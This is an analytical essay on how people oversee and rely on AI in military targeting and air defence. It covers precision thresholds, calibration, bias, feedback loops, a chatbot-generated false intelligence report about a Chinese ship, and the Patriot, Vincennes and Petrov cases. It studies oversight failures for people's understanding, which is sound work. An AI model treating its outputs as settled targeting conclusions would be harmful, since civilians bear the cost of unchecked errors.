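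Other recent experiments suggest that reviewers have limited room to improve on a machine. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of items, so a perfect rule for choosing between them could have raised accuracy by at most 8.9 percentage points over the AI alone. Simply combining their judgments raised it by 0.4 points. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people and found that those with AI assistance corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. None of this work involved military targeting, where people and AI could share more or fewer errors.

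Reviewers may also become less independent the longer they use a system. Von Felten and colleagues asked 46 people to diagnose colds, influenza or dengue fever from symptoms, first alone and then with advice from one of two models. One model's training data contained far too many dengue cases, and participants were wary of it. When their first answer was wrong and its advice was right, they switched only 12 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for the balanced model. But the longer they worked with the skewed model, the more often they chose dengue before seeing its advice. The researchers added this last analysis after registering their plans, so the result is tentative. If the same happens to intelligence analysts, recording their judgments before they receive advice would not fully protect those judgments from the machine's influence.

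The approval rate does not show how well a reviewer is doing. Suppose two reviewers each approve 18,000 of the 27,800 flagged people. One picks at random and approves about 11,650 fighters. The other distinguishes perfectly and approves all 18,000 fighters. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore separates the loss from following advice too often or too rarely from the loss caused by failing to tell good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adds that people who accept everything from an accurate system may perform well without relying on it appropriately, because they are merely complying.

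### When following a recommendation is worthwhile

Even a precise estimate of how often a recommendation is right does not settle whether to follow it. That also depends on the stakes. Let *P* be the probability that the recommendation is right, *B* the benefit of a correct action and *C* the cost of a wrong one, both compared with doing nothing. Following the recommendation has an expected value of *P*·*B* − (1 − *P*)·*C*, and rejecting it has a value of zero. Following is therefore better when:

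*P* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. *The threshold model revisited* traces the medical version to Pauker and Kassirer. *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making* writes the threshold in an equivalent form, 1/(1 + *B*/*C*), where *B* is the benefit of a correct action and *C* is the harm of a wrong one. The threshold therefore depends only on the ratio of the two. It is 50 percent if the harm equals the benefit, 75 percent if the harm is three times as large, and 90 percent if it is nine times as large.

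In the invented territory, all three rows of the table pass the 50 percent threshold, but only review with separate evidence passes the 75 percent threshold, which applies when a wrong action does three times as much harm as a correct action does good. At that ratio, acting on every flag without review does net harm equal to the benefit of 11,400 correct actions. Review with the same evidence reduces the net harm to 8,460 on the same scale. Review with separate evidence produces a net benefit of 1,500, even though it rejects 1,800 real fighters.

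These totals count every flag equally, but the threshold applies to each recommendation separately. A batch with an average precision of 65 percent may include some people who are almost certainly fighters and others who probably are not. Most classifiers produce a score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which the system flags a person. In Wolf's hypothetical example, people who show every feature of a target profile are targets 99 percent of the time, but only half of all targets show every feature. Lowering the cut-off to 90 percent of the features finds more targets but also flags more civilians. The people just above the new cut-off are less likely to be targets than the average flagged person, so the average precision overstates the chance that they are targets.

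Choosing a cut-off involves an implicit judgment about *B* and *C*. If the weakest flag that staff act on has a 50 percent chance of being right, they are treating a wrong strike as no worse than failing to strike a real target. Whoever sets the cut-off has made part of the decision before an operator sees a name.

The threshold is a decision model, not the legal test for an attack. Assigning a low value to *C* does not make it lawful for a state to attack people who are probably civilians. Wolf points out that the ban on intentionally attacking civilian objects applies regardless of military cost, although cost does affect which precautions are feasible, and the law has its own rule for cases of doubt. The model also leaves out the option of waiting to collect more evidence, which is often better than following or rejecting the recommendation when the target is not about to move or attack.

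### Why calibration breaks down in war

Operators can calibrate their trust only if they find out when the system was right. Byun and Wilder observe that getting predictions from a model is much easier than learning the truth. After a strike on a building, nobody may establish whether the man killed was a fighter, and if the reviewer rejected the flag, there may be no investigation. Suppose investigators in the invented territory establish the status of 20 flagged people chosen at random. The share who are fighters could easily be anywhere from 45 to 85 percent, a range too wide to distinguish a precision of 65 percent from one of 77 percent.

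Without a record of results, operators have to base their trust in a system on other information. Lee and See note that early trust can depend mainly on what people have heard about the system's purpose. They also warn that operators may monitor a highly trusted system less, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. Mayer (2023), in *Trusting machine intelligence*, adds that operators sometimes have no second source to check a system against.

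A correct estimate of precision can become outdated when conditions change. Suppose most fighters leave the invented territory and their share of the million residents falls to 0.5 percent. The classifier still finds 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, but it now flags 4,500 fighters and 9,950 civilians. Its precision has fallen from 65 to 31 percent with no change to the software. A successful campaign could have the same effect, because each fighter killed or captured lowers fighters' share of the remaining population.

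Trust usually lags behind such changes. Lee and See describe experiments in which a fault affected trust most at first and less over time. An equation that included this delayed effect explained between 60 and 86 percent of the variation in operators' reliance. Operators in that setting could see the faults, but when precision falls because the population has changed, operators may see nothing that would prompt them to adjust their trust.

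Many systems display a confidence score, which would solve much of the problem if accurate. *Characterizing Decision-Analysis Performances of Risk Prediction Models Using ADAPT Curves* defines a well-calibrated model as one where close to *x* of every 100 people given a predicted probability of *x* percent have the disease. A score from 1 to 100, like Lavender's, looks like a probability, but users cannot treat it as one until someone has compared it with known outcomes, preferably where the system is in use.

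*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a US Air Force test, which Military Times dates to 2021, of an experimental program for recognising missiles. Developers had given the program images of a single missile taken at an oblique angle. When it received images of several missiles from another sensor, at a nearly vertical angle, it was right about 25 percent of the time, but its confidence score was 90 percent. If acting wrongly is three times as bad as wrongly holding back, an operator should act only when the chance of being right is above 75 percent. An operator who believed the score would have acted, even though the true figure was far below that threshold. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, gave only rough percentages and blamed the training data. Mayer suggests that operators in a hurry may not look at confidence scores at all.

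Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on one group. Wolf gives the example of software trained where most targets belong to one ethnic group and most civilians to another. If an army then uses the software where civilians belong to the same group as the training targets, it may flag those civilians far more often. The ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024) warns that such systems could treat all civilian men as combatants.

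Suppose one district of the invented territory has 100,000 residents, 2 percent of them fighters, as elsewhere. Many families there share phones, and the classifier wrongly flags 5 percent of the district's civilians. If it wrongly flags about 0.56 percent of civilians elsewhere, the average across the territory is still 1 percent and overall precision is still 65 percent. But precision is 27 percent in the district and 77 percent outside it, so the published figure overstates precision in the district and understates it elsewhere.

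An operator who knew this could reject every flag from the district, which would remove half the false flags and a tenth of the true ones. This matches the result of the reviewer with separate evidence and requires no new intelligence about any individual. However, the system would no longer find any fighters there. The operator would also first have to learn that the district was different, and a random check of 20 flags would include only about five from it.

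## How data and model errors reach the operator

The classifier in the invented territory wrongly flagged 1 percent of civilians, but that figure was an assumption. In real systems, some causes of error arise before developers write any code. On an analyst's screen, the resulting errors often look just like correct results.

Researchers use "bias" to mean a consistent skew in a system's output, whereas automation bias is a tendency in the person using the system. In *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Blanchard and Bruun (2024) distinguish two meanings of the word. The neutral sense covers any skew towards particular conditions, so a self-driving car trained on London streets is biased towards London. The narrower sense covers only skews that treat a group of people unfairly, which is what most governments have raised concerns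 about. Operators need to know about both, because a model that fails in snow can mislead them as much as one that fails on an ethnic minority.

*The problem of algorithmic bias in AI-based military decision support systems* (Bode and Bhila, 2024) sorts bias by its origin. Preexisting bias comes from society and the data that record it, technical bias comes from design, and emergent bias comes from the way people use a system. An error can therefore start in society, in the dataset, in the design, or in use. Many of the military examples are hypothetical because armed forces disclose almost nothing about their training data.

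### Bias in society: who is under surveillance

A dataset can be correct in every entry and still mislead. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a military's record of the terrorist cells it has targeted in a region. If the military watched some places or groups more closely than others, it will have found more cells among them, and the record will reflect where it looked as well as where the cells were.

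Suppose two districts each have 50,000 residents, including 1,000 fighters. An intelligence service has long distrusted the northern district and devotes 80 percent of its surveillance to it. The service correctly identifies 400 fighters in the north and 100 in the south. A model trained on these records will learn that northerners are four times as likely to be fighters, although the true rates are equal. If the service then divides its surveillance according to where it found fighters before, the north will get 80 percent again. The gap will persist as long as the service does this, and an audit of the records will find no mistakes.

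Deleting addresses and ethnicity from the data may not solve the problem. Blanchard and Bruun point out that models find patterns developers are unlikely to notice. In the example, a model could work out someone's district from the phone masts that carried their calls.

### Bias in datasets: who counts as a combatant

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. Labelling equipment is laborious but fairly objective. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's 2026 book on Project Maven.

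A photograph cannot settle whether a man without a uniform is a combatant. SIPRI's *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence and Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* explains that in wars against armed groups, whether someone is a lawful target depends mainly on what they do. Civilians become lawful targets by taking a direct part in the fighting or by performing a function that shows membership of an armed group. This legal judgment often rests on thin evidence and can stop being true, but a training dataset usually reduces it to a yes or a no. The labels can also be too broad. An unnamed source told +972 Magazine that Lavender's training data included civil defence workers.

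Wrong labels are hard to detect later. If labellers mark civil defence workers as militants, the model will learn to flag people like them, and developers who test it against labels from the same source will count those flags as correct.

Datasets also lack examples of rare events. Images of soldiers surrendering are scarce, so a model has few from which to learn what surrender looks like. Bode and Bhila describe the general problem, called class imbalance, in which an algorithm is worse at recognising a category because that category appears less often in the data. Developers can add synthetic examples once someone notices that the category has too few real ones.

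### Bias in design: the choice of proxies

Since no sensor can detect combatant status, developers use proxies, which are measurable features that stand in for it. SIPRI discusses proxies such as using prepaid phone cards and moving in groups with weapons. In some communities, many civilians use prepaid phones, and men carry guns to hunt or fire them at celebrations. A system might also recognise surrender by arms raised above the head, though people in some cultures may signal it differently. These cases come from the research literature and a 2025 workshop where 15 experts discussed hypothetical systems. They illustrate how proxies can fail but are not evidence of how often they do.

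A proxy can be much more common among fighters than among civilians and still be nearly useless by itself. If 60 percent of fighters and 30 percent of civilians in the invented territory have prepaid phones, only about 4 percent of the people with such phones are fighters. A model would combine this feature with others, but several of these features may occur together for innocent reasons. A poor family, for example, might have prepaid phones, share them and change numbers often.

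Militaries relied on proxies long before AI, for instance by assuming that men of a certain age in a certain place were lawful targets. Acheson (2025) argued in a United Nations talk, *Presentation on the Legal and Humanitarian Implications of Bias in Military AI*, that AI amplifies human bias as well as replicating it. One reason to think so is that a mistaken assumption in a model affects every person the model scores, not just the cases one analyst handles.

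Some of SIPRI's experts thought that judgments based on behaviour are more vulnerable to bias than those based on physical features. US models are moving towards identifying behaviour. In 2025 the director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which builds Maven's image-recognition models, said that new models would cover equipment "or even behaviors that we want to prioritize" (ExecutiveGov, 2025).

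Proxies can also leave people out of an assessment. A system that uses phone activity to estimate how many civilians are near a target will miss those who have no phone. The officer then sees a low estimate of civilian harm and has no reason to question it. SIPRI sets aside cases in which a system misses lawful targets, such as female fighters when the training images showed only men, because these cases pose no humanitarian risk. But such omission errors could be fatal for an operator who relies on the system to warn of an ambush.

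### Bias in use: new terrain, old data and deception

A model can work well in conditions that match its training data and fail in others. Blanchard and Bruun give the example of a threat-detection tool trained on rural data that becomes inaccurate in a city. The same problem occurred with Maven, which Bode and Bhila note began as an aid to labelling data for the campaign against Islamic State. *Point, click, destroy* reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan had a 30 percent rate in the Philippines, where the background was thick green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine, the algorithms performed poorly in snow and on Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off.

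*Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a study by the US think tank SCSP, describes automated image recognition before the 2000s as sensitive to weather, lighting and terrain, which reinforced a belief that only human analysts could interpret complex scenes. Some resistance to newer tools may therefore come from experience with older ones.

Conditions can also change while a system stays in the same place. SIPRI calls this data drift and gives the example of disability, which affects around 16 percent of people in peacetime and up to 30 percent during conflict. A model that estimates civilian harm from pre-war data will undercount people who can't easily leave. Ordinary records go out of date too. Military Times cites preliminary findings that US coordinates for a strike on an Iranian school came from intelligence that did not show the school.

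Deception differs from drift because the enemy chooses the conditions in which the model fails. A decoy can produce a false detection, which an analyst has a chance to reject, but a well-hidden launcher produces no detection for anyone to review. Fighters who learn that prepaid phones attract attention can switch to something else, while civilians have no reason to. If the share of fighters with prepaid phones in the invented territory falls from 60 to 10 percent, having one becomes a sign that a person is a civilian, but a model trained on the old data will still treat it as a sign that the person is a fighter.

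False material can also make people reject true information. In August 2026 Admiral Frank Bradley, head of US Special Operations Command, said hostile actors with simple AI tools were undermining leaders' confidence in digital information, according to Defense One (2026). An enemy could benefit from that loss of confidence even if no one believed its fakes.

### Accuracy compared with human analysts

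In the best-known comparison between Maven and human analysts, from 2024, analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, and Maven about 60 percent. Maven's training data consisted largely of desert scenes, and its success rate fell in other environments.

Earlier accuracy figures for Maven vary widely. Its first algorithm went to the Middle East in December 2017 to analyse video from ScanEagle drones. A week into the trials, it identified people, vehicles and types of building with about 80 percent accuracy, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven*. A Lawfare review of Manson's book reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were wrong, and that special operators at first found the software so useless that they disconnected it.

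Both accounts could be true if their figures measure different things. Suppose some footage shows 100 vehicles, and a model marks 80 of them but also marks 90 rocks and sheds. It has found 80 percent of the vehicles, but 53 percent of its detections are wrong. Neither account specifies its measure, and neither does the 2024 comparison. An operator deciding whether to believe a yellow box needs to know the share of boxes that are right, while a commander worried about missed launchers needs to know the share of launchers found.

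Although the analysts scored higher than the machine, they may still do better with it than without it. They can examine only a fraction of the imagery, so a less accurate system may still find things in the rest. It may also catch what people miss in footage they are watching. Lawfare describes a live US raid in which an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. Operators who disconnected the system because most of its detections were wrong would also have lost this correct one.

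All of these figures are old, and more recent official statements focus on speed. In a 2025 Cipher Brief interview, *Leveraging AI in No-Fail Mission for U.S. Intelligence*, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then the NGA's director, was asked about progress with AI and said that latency, the delay before results arrive, had improved by 80 percent in a year. He stressed that the agency had to be correct but gave no accuracy figure. He explained that the task is hard because an object of interest fills about 0.02 percent of a satellite image, compared with about 80 percent for a face at an airport passport gate, and someone may be trying to hide the object.

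NGA's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* advertises "high accuracy" without giving a number. In its 2026 explainer, CSIS writes that the Maven Smart System has by all accounts improved dramatically since 2024, but it doesn't give an accuracy rate either. The models are probably much better now, but these statements don't show how much better, or whether the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar terrain has narrowed.

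The NGA has begun to evaluate models formally. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* describes an accreditation scheme that covers accuracy, reliability and security and uses a standard model card, a short document summarising a model's properties. The agency had accredited two models at the time of the article. Operators who review detections could calibrate their trust better if they received these cards and the cards broke accuracy down by terrain and season.

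### From a score to a target

An image model typically gives each object it marks a score for every class it was trained to recognize. Suppose it scores one vehicle at 0.62 for missile launcher, 0.30 for fuel truck and 0.08 for everything else. If the cut-off is 0.60, the software draws a box around the vehicle and labels it "launcher". A vehicle that scored 0.99 for missile launcher would get the same box and label. Unless the display includes the scores, the analyst cannot see that the first identification was less certain, or that fuel truck was the second most likely class.

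Uncertainty can also be lost when one system's output feeds another. Suppose an analyst is 80 percent sure that a phone belongs to a certain man. If it does, there is an 80 percent chance that he is a fighter, and if he is, an 80 percent chance that he is in a particular building. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. If each stage passes on its conclusion without the probability, the officer at the end receives a name and an address and may know only that the last step was 80 percent reliable. An officer who needs 75 percent confidence to act would then wrongly think the case had met the threshold.

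Calling an AI output a "target" implies a legal conclusion that the output does not establish. SIPRI stresses that AI outputs are only statistical estimates of whether a person or object is targetable, and that they cannot replace the judgment about context that the law requires. But an entry on a target list looks the same whether or not anyone has made that judgment.

### When approvals become new data

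The 18th Airborne Corps uses analysts' decisions to refine an image-recognition model. This works well if the analysts catch the model's mistakes, but if they defer to it, the model is refined on its own errors as if they were correct answers.

In the invented territory, the classifier flagged 27,800 people, of whom 65 percent were fighters. The reviewer who saw only the classifier's evidence approved 26,820 of the people flagged, and the reviewer with separate evidence approved 21,100. A developer who treated approvals as correct answers would calculate the classifier's precision as 96 percent from the first reviewer's decisions and 76 percent from the second's. Its true precision is 65 percent in both cases, so the developer would overestimate it more by relying on the reviewer who had no separate evidence.

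If the developer retrains the model on the weaker reviewer's approvals, a third of the training examples labeled "fighters" will be civilians. The 2,000 fighters the model failed to flag will not be among those examples, and if the developer labels unflagged people as civilians, the model will learn to miss people like them. Mistaken strikes will also add false examples to the data if the military records everyone it kills as a fighter unless someone proves otherwise.

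Bode and Bhila describe a similar loop, in which a system repeatedly flags people of one gender and appearance from one neighbourhood and comes to treat everyone who fits that description as a threat. They also say that targeting systems may be meant to increase the number of suspects by connecting more and more people to those already identified. A review after each use could break the loop, but without one the biased outputs become data for later decisions. Bode and Bhila argue that learning systems can behave this way, but they do not document the loop in a particular military system.

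The feedback loop can also include people. Bode and Bhila cite research in which people picked up an AI system's bias, and they warn that users may reproduce it even after they stop working with the system. An armed force that switches off a faulty system and has the same analysts redo the work may therefore get some of the same errors.

### Language models and their sources

Errors in a language model's summary can be harder for operators to spot than errors in image detection. A detection comes with the image, so an analyst can look at the marked vehicle and see whether the picture is blurred. A summary may combine dozens of documents, and unless the software links each statement to its source, the reader has nothing to check it against. The model may have missed a document, misread one or invented a detail, and the wording may not reveal the error because an unsupported sentence can be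 as clear as a well-supported one.

Some data sources are easy to contaminate. Fortune (2024) described a search tool from Primer AI that covers 100 languages and draws on Twitter, Telegram, Reddit and Discord. Primer listed targeting among the tool's uses. Anyone can post on those platforms, including an enemy who wants to plant a false report.

Errors can also pass from an image model to a language model. CSIS describes an example that Palantir published in March 2026, in which Maven took in object detections from an outside AI system and language-model agents analysed them. In another example, the agents used detections from drone sensors to recommend next steps. If the image model had mistaken a fuel truck for a launcher, the agents could have based their recommendation on a launcher that wasn't there, and a reader would have had to go back two stages to find the mistake.

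### The false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a false intelligence report produced with the help of an AI chatbot circulated in the US military. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. Lillis and Cohen reported the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), citing four people familiar with it.

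According to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about a Chinese ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The intelligence came from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii. The chatbot combined open sources with classified signals intelligence from government databases and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

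The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of CNN's sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board, and the other two said aircraft were already in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the intelligence behind the report, found the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

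CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and it is unclear whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, or whether the analyst checked its answer against the manifest. The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst with discovering that AI had generated the report. Ynet and Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, write that officials discovered this and that the analyst wrote the report, a version that fits the other details better. There is no official confirmation. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and US Central Command did not immediately answer a request for comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

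The analyst may have shown automation bias, but the officers who acted on the report probably did not, because they apparently did not know AI was involved. They trusted a familiar kind of document, and Schuler notes that its format apparently made the flawed analysis look like conventional intelligence. Training those officers to be sceptical of AI would not have helped unless the report had disclosed how the analyst produced it. The military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying AI-generated information and were using different tools and safety procedures.

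The chatbot's wrong answer determined what the military did until officials went back to the intelligence behind it, even though people kept formal authority at every step. The officials had time to check because the target was a ship. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Analysts also misread documents without AI, and nobody has published how many AI-assisted reports were right or how many false ones went uncaught.

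## Air defence: decisions made in seconds

An air-defence crew may have a minute to decide whether a dot on a radar screen is a missile or a friendly aircraft, far less time than officials had when they called off the boarding of the Chinese ship. Armed forces have automated much of this work for decades, and the official inquiries into their worst mistakes are public, at least in summary.

### Consent and veto

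The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft from the ground. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the shot, an arrangement known as management by consent. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which is known as management by exception.

The two modes differ in what happens if the operator does nothing. Suppose a system labels 100 radar tracks as missiles, but only 90 are missiles and the other 10 are friendly aircraft. The crew's checks are always right, but there is time to check only half the tracks of each kind. In automatic mode, the system fires on all 90 missiles and the five unchecked aircraft. In semi-automatic mode, a crew that refuses to fire on unchecked tracks hits no aircraft but doesn't engage 45 of the missiles. If the crew instead approves every unchecked track, the result is the same as in automatic mode.

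A rule requiring the crew's consent to fire protects friendly aircraft only if the crew treats an unfinished check as a reason to hold fire. That is hard when the track seems to be heading for them. As the deadline gets shorter, the crew checks fewer tracks, and the machine's classification determines more of the decisions to fire or hold.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, traces the firing logic of Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where the air is crowded and mistaken identity is much more likely. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles move too fast for people to control each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic against Iraqi Scuds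 in 1991. The Army was pleased with the results and then reduced its operators' training and experience. Its 2002 manual made automatic mode the default.

### The British Tornado

The first fatal error came early in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the jet was returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March, local time. As it began to descend, its flight path met Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on radars. The criteria were broad because they covered many such missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have.

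A symbol on the crew's screen marked the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent a "friend or foe" query, which an aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and got no reply. The Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without triggering a cockpit warning. The battery could also have checked for an unencrypted code that all coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded the codes.

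The crew had few other ways to check. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery and had no data link for the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, three minutes passed between the classification and the destruction of the jet, including the interceptor's flight.

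The British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, so waiting might have saved the aircraft's crew. But the Army had trained its air defence crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused their training on spotting false alarms. The US inquiry concluded that the crew that shot down the Tornado fired in perceived self-defence and followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

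The Ministry of Defence does not name the operating mode, but it describes the crew deciding and then launching, which suggests the system was in semi-automatic mode. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* also reports that an operator confirmed the engagement in some of the 2003 incidents. If the mode was semi-automatic, the crew had formal authority over the shot and used it to approve the system's mistake.

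### The American F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted another check before any launch. According to Hawley, they kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April this safeguard failed. Patriot displayed a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The battalion's tactical director ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". The director meant only to prepare the launchers, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it neared the supposed missile, found a US Navy F/A-18 instead and killed the pilot.

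The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives a different version, based on US Central Command's summary, in which two batteries and a command centre each mistook the jet for a missile and the centre ordered the launch of two interceptors. The accounts differ on whether anyone intended to fire. Hawley's account explains how a person could give the decisive order without knowing it, but it rests on his later work with the Army, and the official summary does not mention the launchers' status.

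Central Command also found that the matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident", but the reports may not have been independent. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that Patriot radars working close together and following the same aircraft could produce false missile tracks. A second battery reporting the same false track would then add no independent evidence, as when the reviewer counts the same phone records twice.

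### What the investigators concluded

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged Patriot's missile defence in Iraq a substantial success. The batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none of the nine caused any damage or deaths. The panel also identified three shortfalls behind the friendly-fire incidents:

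- The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises. The crew's failure to get a reply from the Tornado was therefore weaker evidence of an enemy than it seemed.
- Air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone".
- Patriot's largely automatic procedures, displays and software suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile engaged.

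That ratio produces the same base-rate problem as in the invented territory. Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in about 41,000 coalition flights, or roughly one in 20,000. But they engaged only nine real missiles, so two of their 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same figure of 18 percent. (Ding's figure of 25 percent includes a third incident, in which a US F-16 destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to it.) A crew could have trusted Patriot because it was almost never wrong about an aircraft, and still have faced nearly a one-in-five chance that its next engagement would be against a friendly aircraft.

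Under the threshold formula, a precision of 82 percent justifies firing unless shooting down a friendly aircraft is more than four and a half times as bad as stopping a missile is good. But that average combines alerts for ballistic missiles with alerts for anti-radiation missiles. All nine correct engagements were against ballistic missiles, so on these figures the only target that Patriot crews fired on after an anti-radiation missile alert was the Tornado, a friendly aircraft.

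The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley agrees that crews had too little, and writes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. But he doubts that people can supervise such systems reliably. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Ding adds that even experienced operators would have had little time or information to overrule Patriot. The power to refuse does not help a crew much if its only evidence comes from the system it is supposed to check.

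After the second shootdown, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot operations, stopped batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to get permission, so in Hawley's view the order removed Patriot from combat. Like the forecasters who abandoned a better model after seeing it err, the Air Force may have overcorrected. The restriction did no harm because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

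### The Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser, was fighting Iranian boats in the Strait of Hormuz when an airliner appeared on its radar. The crew mistook it for an Iranian F-14 fighter. They decided to fire about four minutes later, and two missiles killed all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and guides missiles against them.

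Some writers cite the disaster as a case of too much faith in automation, but Kahn and colleagues see it as a case of too little. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, they write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian aircraft and that the crew did not seem to recognise this. Their later West Point study makes the stronger claim that the crew rejected the correct output, and presents this as a harm of algorithm aversion. For this it cites only the earlier paper, which relies on a 2018 magazine article rather than the official investigation.

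That investigation, known as the Fogarty report, found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, according to Ding. The data showed the plane climbing, as an airliner leaving an airport would, but the crew reported that it was descending towards the ship. This counts against the view that the crew trusted Aegis too much, since a crew that had followed the altitude readings would have been less likely to fire.

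It supports the second reading only in part. The system showed the plane's altitude but did not advise that the plane was civilian, and the crew appears to have misunderstood the data rather than rejected it. The Navy and Congress blamed stress and "scenario fulfilment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit. The crew had reason to expect one, since intelligence had warned of an assault that weekend and an Iraqi jet had hit another US ship the year before.

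The displays were easy to misread. Aegis showed an aircraft's altitude but not whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings over time in their heads or on paper. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for a rate-of-change indicator in the 1970s. Some of the crew may also have mistaken a falling range for a falling altitude.

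A third explanation, reconstructed by Navy captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, does involve trust in the machine. Aegis may have automatically given the airliner a new track number and assigned the old one to a US Navy plane landing on a carrier far away. Crew members who asked about the old number would have received a correct answer about the wrong aircraft. If this happened, they made a fatal mistake by believing the system. Ding considers the account possible but unproven.

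So neither automation bias nor algorithm aversion fits this case well. The official finding that people were to blame also partly reflects what the investigators focused on. Their 153-page report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times and never mentions RCA.

### How the Army and Navy run similar machines

Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same choices of automation, but Kahn and colleagues found that the two services governed them differently.

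| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Fires only on consent | Semi-automatic mode | "Auto SM" setting |
| Fires unless stopped | Automatic mode | "Auto-Special" setting |
| Usual practice | Automatic by default | Several sailors identify each track, even in automated modes |
| Training | Trust the system | Expect some equipment to fail |
| Fatal error | Crews accepted false classifications | Crew misread accurate data |

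The evidence for this pattern is thin. The Navy manual that warns of faulty friend-or-foe equipment dates from 1991, three years after the Vincennes disaster, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. The same manual tells sailors who are short of time and get no correct reply to assume that a contact is an enemy. A Patriot crew in 2003 would have assumed the same about a Tornado that did not reply.

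The two systems differ in crew as well as policy. According to slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004), a Patriot officer identifies the track and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires. A cruiser has a roomful of specialists. A few disasters 15 years apart cannot establish which service's approach is safer.

The Navy and the Army both consulted operators too late when developing Aegis and Patriot. Ding found that contractors worked from fixed specifications and heard from operators only when changes were expensive. Government auditors found that Aegis crews could guess the direction and timing of test attacks. Trials had shown that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither fixed the fault nor taught crews about it.

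The Army has since accepted that Patriot can be wrong and now teaches crews how to question a classification. Hawley reported in 2017 that training was still too short and that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Petrov's false alarm

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite warning system, indicated that the United States had launched a nuclear missile. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and was on alert for retaliation. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, soon had five apparent launches on his screen. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had probably triggered the warnings.

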